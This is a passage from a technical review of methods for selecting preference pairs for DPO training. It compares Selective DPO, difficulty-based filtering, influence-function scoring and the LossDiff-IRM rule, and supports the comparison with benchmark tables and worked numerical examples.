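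Curci and colleagues also found that learning rates suitable for the original dataset could make a model trained on single pairs worse than it was before DPO. They searched much lower rates to make the comparison fairer, which may have prevented damage but also limited how much the models could learn. They never tested Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that matched Tülu 3. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on that pair would most directly show whether the generators or the trained model made the difference.

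The choice of benchmark may explain much of the conflict with Pan and colleagues, who found that chosen quality matters most. They also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2. Taking chosen responses from Qwen 3B and rejected ones from 1.5B, instead of from 1.5B and 0.5B, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.8 to 36.1. The average of the other ten benchmarks rose only from 63.6 to 66.1. AlpacaEval 2 scores therefore seem to depend far more on which model wrote the responses. The findings are also partly compatible, since both groups got worse results when the chosen responses were very weak.

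For now, the size rule is best used as an inexpensive supplement to judged pairs. The safest approach is to take chosen responses from a model about as good as the one being trained, and rejected responses from a model clearly worse than both. Before training, a developer can repeat the style test by fitting a classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses by length and formatting, then testing it on new prompts, separately for each kind of task. If the classifier scores well, the developer should check which features it relies on, because a longer response may be longer for a good reason, such as showing the steps of a calculation. If a feature has nothing to do with quality, the developer can filter the pairs, standardize the formatting or add other generators. Any trial run before full training should cover several learning rates and use the SFT model as the baseline.

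## Filtering pairs by their difficulty for the model

Even a carefully built dataset may contain pairs that do the model more harm than good. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that a pair can be harmful simply because it is too difficult for the model being trained, even if its label is correct. Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easier pairs. Other researchers recommend training only on the hardest ones.

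### How Selective DPO ranks pairs

Gao and colleagues start by measuring how long a model takes to learn each pair. During DPO, they track the implicit reward margin of held-out pairs. A pair's learned step is the training step after which its margin stays above 0.4. If the margin is 0.1 at step 100, 0.5 at step 200, 0.3 at step 300 and at least 0.6 from step 400 onward, the learned step is about 400, because the rise at step 200 didn't last. With their $\beta$ of 0.01, a margin of 0.4 means the chosen response's log-probability has gained 40 more than the rejected one's.

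They measured the learned steps of 300 UltraFeedback pairs in 40 training runs, training four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten samples of data each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time, so a pair's difficulty isn't just due to chance in a particular run.

Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, which is too expensive for a whole dataset. Selective DPO therefore uses validation loss, which is the DPO loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ on a pair that the model hasn't trained on. For each of the four models, the average learned step and the average validation loss had a correlation of at least 0.92. The full method has four steps:

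1. Split the dataset randomly into halves and train a copy of the SFT model on each half with DPO. Do this for three different splits, which gives six auxiliary models.
2. For each pair, calculate the loss under the three auxiliary models that didn't train on it, and take the average.
3. Rank the pairs from lowest to highest loss and keep a fixed share from the top of the list.
4. Train the original SFT model on the kept pairs with DPO, from easy to hard.

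Six runs on half the data take about as much compute as three ordinary runs. The table shows how the method would rank six invented pairs and keep half of them. The margin column gives the implicit reward margin that corresponds to the average loss.

| Pair | Loss, split 1 | Loss, split 2 | Loss, split 3 | Average | Margin | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.26 | Yes |
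| B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.57 | Yes |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Yes |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | No |
| E | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.01 | No |
| F | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.46 | No |

The method averages over several splits because, with only the first, it would have kept D instead of B. The three pairs it removes, D, E and F, are hard in different ways. The auxiliary models rank D correctly, but only by a small margin. What they learned from other pairs doesn't help them separate the two responses in E, and it makes them favor the rejected response in F. The cut-off treats all three alike, and it would remove half of the pairs even if all of them were easy.

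### Gains and costs

Gao and colleagues kept the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback pairs. The table compares Selective DPO with ordinary DPO and WPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose responses the model is unlikely to generate.

| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 |
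| Mistral-7B-SFT | Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | WPO | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

Gao and colleagues' method had a length-controlled win rate 12.0 points higher than DPO's for Mistral and 6.7 points higher for Llama, but only 2.7 and 1.8 points higher than WPO's. They took the DPO scores from an earlier paper but tuned the learning rate for their own method. Zhou and colleagues had reached 20.6 with ordinary DPO when they trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, so part of the 12-point gain may come from better settings.

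In a fairer comparison, Gao and colleagues tuned DPO's learning rate on the full dataset and reused it for the filtered data. Filtering still helped all four models, on both UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner dataset from the company Argilla. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

Selective DPO also makes responses longer, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Correcting for length raises the scores of the DPO models in the table but lowers those of the Selective DPO models. The effect was much larger when Pang, Zhu and colleagues reran the method with GPT-4.1 as the judge (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, 2026).

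| Starting model | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | Selective DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 9.4 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-SFT | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

Selective DPO won more comparisons with all three models, but after correction for length it did slightly worse than DPO with two of them. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-controlled win rate was 3.3, against 19.5 for DPO. A gap that large looks more like a failed run than a fair test, and Pang and colleagues were testing Selective DPO as a rival to their own method. Still, their results make the original gains seem less certain.

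Filtering can also remove the examples that teach a particular skill. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the Mistral model scored 40.7 after SFT, 30.4 after DPO and only 14.5 after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the low score to the fact that many of the hard pairs were about math, and that the model often wrote a correct answer in a conversational style instead of the format the test requires. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6. The other three models scored only 0.8 to 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO.

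### Is a hard pair beyond the model's capacity?

Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their main evidence comes from training Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, from easy to hard. The models improved at first and then got worse. Gao and colleagues estimated the best stopping point by fitting a parabola to scores from ten runs per model. It came after 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

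They also tested other explanations for the decline on Mistral. Mixing random pairs into every batch didn't prevent it, so the model wasn't simply forgetting the easy pairs by the time it reached the hard ones. Changing the learning rate didn't help either.

One test for wrong labels flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still fell. This rules out only that most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping every label would make 70% wrong. A better test flipped only the labels that conflicted with the reward model ArmoRM's scores. On UltraFeedback, this raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by only 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, so errors that ArmoRM can detect explain little of the gain from filtering.

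Neither test can fix an ambiguous label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better of two responses 95% of the time if their true rewards differ by 3, but only 55% of the time if they differ by 0.2. Labels for such close pairs are unreliable, and flipping them doesn't make them more reliable.

The pairs suggest several reasons for a high loss. In the three easiest Argilla pairs, the rejected response is in a childish voice, full of giggling and bouncing, while the chosen one is a plain answer. In one of the three hardest, the chosen response also has a childish voice and the rejected one is simply "Yes." A model that has learned from other pairs to avoid this voice will get this pair wrong. The loss is high because the pair conflicts with the rest of the dataset, and a larger model wouldn't necessarily do better. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as likely to be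 mislabeled, among other problems.

Pairs around the 60% mark, where performance began to fall, fit the capacity explanation better. Their labels were correct, but they included difficult tasks such as adding very large numbers and translating Japanese into Filipino. However, their loss might instead be high because few other pairs in the dataset cover similar tasks.

Another possible explanation for the results across model sizes is that the same 19% of pairs harm every model. A 14B model might rank nearly all of them last, so it could safely use the other 81% of the data. A 3B model might rank pairs less accurately and scatter the harmful ones through the last 36%. To separate the two explanations, one could train the 3B model on pairs ranked by the 14B model and see whether the share of data that gives the best results rises. Gao and colleagues tried only the reverse, training a 7B model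 on pairs ranked by a 3B model. This helped, though slightly less than using the 7B model's own ranking, which fits both explanations.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence against a simple limit on what the model can learn in *Less is More*. They trained a 3B model on 2,000 random pairs and used it to calculate the implicit reward margin of every pair in a dataset. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The training loss fell about as quickly on pairs with the most negative margins as on pairs with the most positive ones, but it stayed higher on pairs with margins near zero. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4.

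| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic-HH conversations | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

The model easily fit the most negative pairs, but training on them made its responses much worse. These pairs were hard only in that they contradicted what the scoring model had learned from other pairs.

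Easy pairs are not always good ones. On the summaries, the pairs with the largest margins did worse than random pairs, while those with the largest gap in reward-model scores reached 66.3. A model may find a pair easy because of a shortcut, such as a difference in length, that has little to do with quality.

Pang and colleagues found that some hard pairs are still useful with a different loss. They measured difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings in UltraFeedback, with a smaller gap meaning a harder pair. They trained Llama-3-8B-SFT with DPO on the easier pairs, then with SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 hardest pairs. This gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.4, compared with 9.4 for DPO on all pairs, and worked better than dropping the hard pairs. This suggests that the model could learn from the chosen responses and that the comparisons were the problem.

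However, the method scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard (16.6 compared with 20.4). It was also very sensitive to the threshold. When Pang and colleagues moved about half of the dataset to the SFT stage, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8.

### The case for training on hard pairs

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward margins. They calculate the margins with a Llama-3-8B model that has already gone through DPO, using its SFT version as the reference model. They then train a different model on the selected pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, trained with DPO on four datasets.

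| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

The hard pairs did as well as the full dataset or better, and preparing and training on them took less time. On Skywork, this took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for DPO on all the pairs. But their advantage over random pairs was only 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 prompts and a win rate of 18%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. All four favor the hard pairs, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

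Qi and colleagues report that keeping 10–15% of the data works best. They tested this only on reward models trained on SHP, a dataset of human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show which share is best for DPO. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, was 62.8% with 5% of the data, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15% and 70.1% with all of it. From 10% up, the share made little difference.

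One argument for choosing hard pairs is that pairs with a small margin have more weight in the DPO gradient. But these margins come from the model that selects the pairs, and every pair has the same weight when training of the other model begins.

A larger gradient isn't necessarily more useful, since mislabeled examples can also produce large gradients. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that negative margins are undesirable, but their method ranks pairs by signed margin and selects the most negative first. If the selecting model favors the rejected response in more than 10% of pairs, every pair in the selected 10% has a negative margin.

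### Easier pairs with perfect labels

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, separate difficulty from labeling errors by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores are correct by definition. They call a pair easy when the two responses' scores are far apart. Easier pairs consistently gave better results for reward models, DPO and GRPO, particularly with smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. Easy pairs were still better when the reward estimates were noisy.

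Wrong labels therefore can't be the only reason that hard pairs are less useful. Another likely reason is that when two responses are almost equally good, most of the differences between them have nothing to do with quality, but DPO still reinforces whatever distinguishes the chosen response. When one response is much better than the other, more of what the model learns is related to quality.

The difference in scores in the oracle experiment is the same whichever model is being trained, so the experiment doesn't show that hard pairs exceed a model's capacity. A capacity limit could explain the larger benefit for small models, but irrelevant differences could also mislead small models more easily. Deng and colleagues also found a larger benefit for the smaller model when they selected 10% of the data by combining implicit margins with reward-model scores. Training on this subset instead of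 all the data raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 39.7 to 46.2, but that of the 14B version only from 50.0 to 50.2.

Other studies that measure difficulty by reward differences mostly find that easy pairs are better. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) reports an average reward of 1.907 for a model trained with DPO on 20,000 easy pairs and 1.859 for one trained on all 80,000. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that keeping pairs with large differences improved reward models, contrary to the results of Qi and colleagues, and that it also helped with DPO. Xiao and colleagues got poor results from pairs with nearly equal scores, which is consistent with these findings.

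### Why the studies disagree

The studies use the word "difficulty" for different measurements, and they also differ in how much data they keep.

| Study | Measure | Pairs kept | Share kept | Models trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | DPO loss under models trained on the other half of the dataset | Lowest loss | 50% of UltraFeedback | 7B–9B SFT models |
| Deng and colleagues | Implicit margin under a small model, combined with reward-model scores | Largest margins | About 10% | 3B–14B |
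| Qi and colleagues | Implicit margin under a separate, already aligned model | Smallest margins | 10% | Tulu-3-8B-SFT |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Difference in oracle scores | Largest differences | 20% | Several sizes |

The disagreement is partly about terms, since a difference in reward scores describes how clearly one response is better, whereas validation loss also depends on what a model has learned. The main conflict is that Gao and colleagues remove the end of the difficulty ranking that Qi and colleagues keep. The DPO loss falls as the implicit margin rises, so the two measures put pairs in the same order of difficulty if the same model calculates both.

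Part of this may be due to which model calculates the margin. In the experiments by Gao, Deng and their colleagues, the scoring models had been trained on a sample of the same dataset, so a very negative margin meant that a pair conflicted with the others. Qi and colleagues used a model that had already been through other preference training. A negative margin there may only mean that the dataset's preferences differ from those the model learned earlier, and the pair could still be good. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same model on both selections.

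The choice of baselines also matters. Qi and colleagues compared their method with "SDPO", which they attribute to Gao and colleagues and describe as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty. Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO doesn't work that way. Qi and colleagues also gave SDPO only 10% of the data, although Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest ones and hurts performance. Most importantly, Qi and colleagues didn't compare pairs with the smallest margins to pairs with the largest margins, using the same model to select both.

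The effects differ greatly in size. On UltraFeedback, all of Qi and colleagues' selection methods led to scores between 16.7 and 18.4, so their setup was not very sensitive to the choice of pairs. In Deng and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, training on the pairs with the largest margins led to a win rate of 89.8, compared with 37.0 for the pairs with the most negative margins. The scores come from different versions of the benchmark, but the second difference is much less likely to be due to chance. On balance, the evidence favors removing the hardest pairs over training only on them.

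This doesn't mean that a developer should keep only pairs the model has already mastered. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two ideas by looking for pairs with a clear difference in quality that the model doesn't yet reflect. Their score is

$$|\Delta r| - |m|,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses and $m$ is the implicit reward margin under the model being trained. A high score means that the reward model sees a large difference and the trained model a small one. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on the top 40% of pairs by this score worked better than selecting by either margin alone.

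The absolute values protect against some wrong labels. In one example, the reward model favored an incorrect answer by 6.2, while the language model favored the correct one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the score would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the mislabeled pair would look valuable. With them, the score is 0.7, below the average of 1.3. The drawback is that pairs on which the language model is confidently wrong also score low, though they might be worth learning from if the label is right.

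With ordinary DPO, the second term is zero for every pair before training starts, so the score is the same as the reward gap. To make them differ, a developer needs either a partly trained model or a loss whose implicit reward doesn't use a reference model.

### Setting a cut-off for a new model

The ranking of pairs by difficulty carries over fairly well from one model to another, but a published cut-off is a poor guide for a different model. Deng and colleagues found that the margins from 1B and 3B models were strongly correlated, and they used a 3B model to select pairs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. A developer can therefore save money by ranking pairs with a small model from the same family, then use the model being trained to find the cut-off. Two auxiliary models, each trained on half of the data, are enough to give every pair a held-out loss. Gao and colleagues got better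 results with more auxiliary models and chose six to balance results against cost.

It is worth finding out why the hard pairs are hard before discarding them. A second judge, ideally one that didn't produce the labels, can score both responses in each pair.

| Second judge's verdict | Likely reason for the high loss | Reasonable action |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly prefers the rejected response | Wrong label | Check a sample, then swap the labels or drop the pairs |
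| Sees little difference | Ambiguous label | Drop the pairs, or try SFT on the chosen responses if they are good |
| Clearly prefers the chosen response | Unfamiliar or demanding task | Keep the pairs for the trials |

None of these studies tested the whole procedure, but it avoids confusing an arithmetic problem with a labeling error. Even a correctly labeled pair may not help on other prompts, and influence estimates are meant to predict whether it will.

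The developer can then train on the easiest 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of the remaining pairs. The best share is probably lower for a small model or a noisy dataset, and higher for a large model or a clean one. Each trial should be compared with training on a random subset of the same size, since fewer pairs also mean fewer updates. The developer should tune the learning rate for both the full and filtered datasets, and repeat the promising settings with different random seeds.

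The tests should report length-controlled scores and cover skills that the hard pairs are likely to teach, such as math and less common languages. Mistral's GSM8K score almost doubled when the share rose from 50% to 60%, which a test of general helpfulness could easily miss. Applying the cut-off separately to each type of task might also keep the filter from removing most of the math pairs. If several cut-offs give similar results, the one that keeps the most data is safer, because the harder pairs may teach skills that the easier ones don't.

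## Estimating how each pair will change the model

Selective DPO scores a pair by how well a model ranks its two responses after training on other pairs. Influence methods instead estimate how training on the pair would change the model's results on a validation set.

### From retraining to a dot product

The most direct way to measure a pair's effect is leave-one-out retraining. A developer trains the model on all the pairs, trains it again without that pair, and compares the two models' validation losses. Doing this for each of 50,000 pairs takes 50,001 training runs.

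Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used an older idea from statistics to avoid the retraining. Instead of removing an example $d$, they calculate what would happen if its weight in the training loss changed by a tiny amount. Let $\nabla \ell(d)$ be the gradient of the loss on the example and $\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}$ the gradient of the average validation loss. The influence of the example is

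$$I(d) = \nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. The sign here is the reverse of Koh and Liang's, so a positive influence means the example helps. Removing it from a set of $n$ examples would raise the validation loss by about $I(d)/n$.

To test the estimate, Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of the 500 most influential images in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. However, unlike a language model, this classifier has a convex loss with a single optimum.

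For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers who work with language models often replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves only a dot product:

$$I(d) \approx \langle \nabla L_{\mathrm{val}},\, \nabla \ell(d) \rangle.$$

One training step on $d$ with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the validation loss by about $\eta$ times the dot product. The dot product resembles the usefulness term from machine teaching, with the validation gradient in place of the unknown direction to the target parameters.

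Leaving out the Hessian makes the estimates less accurate, because the Hessian accounts for what the model already learns from the other training examples. When Koh and Liang left it out for a classifier that separates 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, although many of them actually did harm.

### The same pair in two models

For DPO, write $u = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ for the direction in which a pair pushes the model. With $N$ validation pairs, the dot product becomes

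$$I(d) = \beta^2\, \sigma(-m)\, \Big\langle \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-m_i)\, u_i,\ u \Big\rangle,$$

where $m$ is the implicit reward margin of the training pair and $m_i$ that of validation pair $i$. A pair has a high influence if it pushes the model in the same direction as the validation pairs that the model hasn't yet learned. If the pair's own margin is already large, $\sigma(-m)$ is close to zero and so is its influence.

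Suppose a model has only two parameters. Raising $a$ makes accurate responses more likely, and raising $b$ makes detailed ones more likely. The validation set has two pairs. In one, the chosen response is more accurate, so $u_1 = (1, 0)$. In the other, it is more detailed, so $u_2 = (0, 1)$. The training pair's chosen response is more detailed but less accurate, so $u = (-1, 1)$. Model A starts with $a$ already raised by 1, and model B starts with $b$ already raised by 1. The table uses $\beta = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1.

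| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in $(a, b)$ so far | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Average push from the validation pairs | (0.13, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.13) |
| Margin on the training pair | −1 | 1 |
| Influence of the training pair | 0.084 | −0.031 |
| Validation loss before a step on the pair | 0.5032 | 0.5032 |
| Validation loss after the step | 0.4954 | 0.5064 |

Model A already favors accuracy, so it gains more from the push toward detail than it loses in accuracy. The same push makes model B worse. Real models can differ in this way even before preference training starts.

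### Why the highest scores weren't the best

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the pairs with the highest influence were not the most useful, in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025, ICLR 2026). They took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, and trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B with DPO for five passes. After each pass, they calculated the influence of every training pair, split the pairs into three equal groups, and continued training on each group separately.

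| Influence | Test loss | Average test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Rises | Falls below zero |
| Medium | Falls steadily | Rises |
| High | Falls, then rises | Keeps rising |

Low-influence pairs misled the model, while high-influence pairs made it overfit. This overfitting explains why the loss and the average margin could rise together. For example, if two test pairs both have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If one margin rises to 8 and the other falls to −2, the average margin rises to 3 and the average loss rises to 1.06. The researchers found the same pattern when they used larger, overlapping groups that each contained 60% of the pairs.

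Zhang and colleagues argue that preference labels are subjective, so the validation gradient is an imperfect guide and extreme influence scores are unreliable. They therefore propose a truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only if its influence lies between a lower and an upper threshold. They also show that estimated influence correlates less with true influence as validation labels get noisier.

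Noise alone doesn't explain why medium scores would beat high ones. If the correlation is 0.5, pairs that score two standard deviations above average should still have a true influence one standard deviation above average, on average. One possible reason is that the dot product grows with the size of a pair's gradient, so the top group may contain many pairs that cause unusually large updates. The estimate is also valid only for a small step, but the experiment trained on the same group for much longer.

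### Two cheap substitutes

Computing exact influence requires a separate gradient for every pair. On one H100 GPU, Zhang and colleagues needed 9 hours and 58 minutes to score the 5,000 pairs for the 1B Llama model. At the same rate, their full UltraFeedback split of 48,908 training and 12,227 validation pairs would take about 75 hours. Using the gradients of only one or a few layers would take less compute but be unreliable, since influence can spread across the whole network.

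They replace it with two scores that need no gradients. The loss difference compares the current model with an auxiliary model trained on the validation set:

$$\mathrm{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta; d) - \ell(\theta_{\mathrm{val}}; d).$$

If the auxiliary model is one small training step away from the current one, so that $\theta_{\mathrm{val}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}$, the loss difference is approximately $\eta$ times the influence. For model A in the example, a step of 0.1 on the validation pairs lowers the loss on the training pair by 0.0084, or 0.1 × 0.084. In practice, the auxiliary model trains for a full pass, so the approximation is less accurate. On Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the loss difference had a correlation of 0.77 with influence.

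The second score, the implicit reward margin, doesn't use the validation set. Its correlation with influence reached 0.67 on the Llama model but had fallen to 0.06 by the fifth pass. This may be because $\sigma(-m)$ in the DPO formula pushes the influence of the best-learned pairs toward zero once margins are large, so a higher margin no longer goes with a higher influence.

The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, works as follows:

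1. Train the model for about one pass on the training pairs, and train the auxiliary model on the validation pairs.
2. Calculate both scores for every training pair.
3. Drop the top and bottom 10% by each score, and keep only the pairs that survive both cuts.
4. Train the model on those pairs for two passes.

If the two scores were unrelated, this would keep 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs, the same share kept for the three largest models. Scoring the 5,000 pairs took 4 minutes and 59 seconds, about 1/120 of the time needed to compute exact influence.

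To check how closely the rule matches exact influence, the researchers divided the number of pairs that both methods selected by the size of the smaller selection. After one pass of DPO, this overlap was 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.67 for loss difference alone and 0.70 for the margin alone. Two random selections that each keep 60% of the pairs would overlap by 0.6 on average, so these numbers overstate the agreement. More convincingly, Pythia-410M did about equally well after training on either selection, winning 86.1% of comparisons on UltraFeedback with the rule and 85.4% with exact influence.

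### Results of the combined rule

The main experiments trained five models on UltraFeedback. The table shows how often each model, after DPO, beat its own SFT version on 1,000 UltraFeedback test prompts. The reward-model column gives the results for a selection of the same size, based on the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses in each pair.

| Model | Share kept | All pairs | Random selection | Reward-model selection | Combined rule |
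|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 77.6 | 74.8 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64% | 61.4 | 61.5 | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 70.5 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 65.9 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 78.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 75.3 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 86.1 |

The rule added between 5.9 and 12.6 points compared with training on all the pairs. The percentages in the paper's text are larger because they are relative. For example, the 11.42% average improvement the paper gives for Llama across four benchmarks is 8.8 points.

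Some of these gains may be smaller than they look. Zhang and colleagues call their win rates length-controlled, but they instruct the judge to ignore length rather than applying a statistical correction. They also chose the 10% cut after comparing several cuts on the same benchmarks. For Llama, the advantage over the reward-model selection was only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

For the two 8B models, most of the improvement seems to come from the loss difference. Selecting pairs by loss difference alone gave Llama a score of 82.4. Selecting them by margin alone gave it 76.9, slightly below its score with all the pairs.

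Training Llama on only the pairs that the rule dropped gave a win rate of 64.3%, far below the 84.0% from the selected pairs. Part of the difference comes from quantity, since the dropped set is little more than half the size of the selected one. The win rate was still above 50%, so training on the dropped pairs did improve on the SFT model.

The selections also depended on the model. Selections for the Pythia models overlapped more with each other than with those for Llama or Qwen. This fits the claim that a pair can help one model and harm another, but selections could also differ between two training runs of the same model. The researchers didn't run the more direct test of training each model on the pairs selected for a different one.

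Other methods sometimes did better than the combined rule. On Qwen3-8B-Base, Huang and colleagues' score, which combines a reward model's margin with the implicit margin, reached 67.8 on UltraFeedback, compared with 67.3 for the combined rule. RS-DPO, which builds new pairs from the model's own responses, scored higher than the combined rule on AlpacaEval (74.1 to 71.5) and on the 80 questions of Vicuna-Bench (71.9 to 67.2). On Llama, the combined rule scored higher than both methods on all four benchmarks. RS-DPO also took longer to prepare the data for Llama, at 4 hours and 34 minutes compared with 2 hours and 14 minutes for the combined rule.

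### Choosing points that are learnable but not yet learned

The loss difference is close to an earlier score from image classification, the reducible holdout loss. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* to avoid wasting training time on examples that a model had already learned or could never learn. The score is the current model's loss on an example minus the loss of a second model trained only on held-out data.

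| Example | Current loss | Loss of the held-out model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mislabeled | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

A rule that picks the highest current loss would choose the mislabeled example. The second model can't predict a wrong label either, so subtracting its loss removes most of the score. The same happens with examples unlike anything in the held-out data. On Clothing-1M, a dataset of a million clothing images, many of them mislabeled, the method reached its target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than random selection, and its final accuracy was 2% higher. The second model could be small and inaccurate. The one in this experiment was 62% accurate, and the researchers reused it to train models with five other architectures.

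Mindermann and colleagues train on the examples with the highest scores, while the combined rule for preference pairs discards the top 10%. A likely reason is that the combined rule scores each pair once and then trains on it for two passes, which gives the model more opportunity to overfit to the highest-scoring pairs. Mindermann and colleagues recalculate the current loss before every update, so an example's score falls once the model has learned it. Preference labels are also more subjective than clothing categories, which may also contribute to the difference.

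### What scoring costs

Fewer training steps don't necessarily mean less computation. Calculating an example's loss requires only a forward pass, which takes about a third as much computation as a full training step on that example. If a method scores 320 examples to choose 32, the scoring takes more than three times as much computation as the training. Mindermann and colleagues assume that spare machines can do the scoring in parallel. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which retested their method on language models, counted the computation for selecting batches against the training budget in its main results, but not the computation for the second model, which can be reused across runs.

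Counted the same way, the combined rule takes more computation than ordinary training on all 48,908 pairs. If one training pass over all the pairs is the unit, the first pass takes 1, the auxiliary model about 0.25, two forward passes for scoring about 0.67, and two final passes over 64% of the pairs 1.28. The total is about 3.2, compared with 2 for ordinary training. A developer would use the rule to get a better model, and would save computation only by reusing the scores across several runs.

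*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for an auxiliary model. The method calculates the current model's loss on an example twice, once normally and once with held-out examples in the prompt, and uses the drop in loss as the score. It updates the scores during training and converts them into weights between 0 and 1 within each batch, so scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 would become weights of 0, 0.375 and 1. It improved results with SFT, DPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference model) while giving the most weight to the highest scores, which again suggests that high scores are less of a problem when they are up to date. The researchers note that the method is limited when a model's own responses, and therefore its training data, change quickly.

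Another shortcut avoids calculating gradients, but it removes almost everything specific to the model. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to match each DPO update to the gradient of a particular user's satisfaction, which an external score $q$ represents. It assumes that the gradients of any two responses are nearly perpendicular and about the same size. At the start of training, its criterion then reduces to $q(y_w) - q(y_l)$, the difference between the two scores, which is the same for every model. The assumption is least plausible for pairs of similar responses, which are the ones most likely to cause likelihood displacement. The method still improved personalized writing compared with standard versions of DPO.

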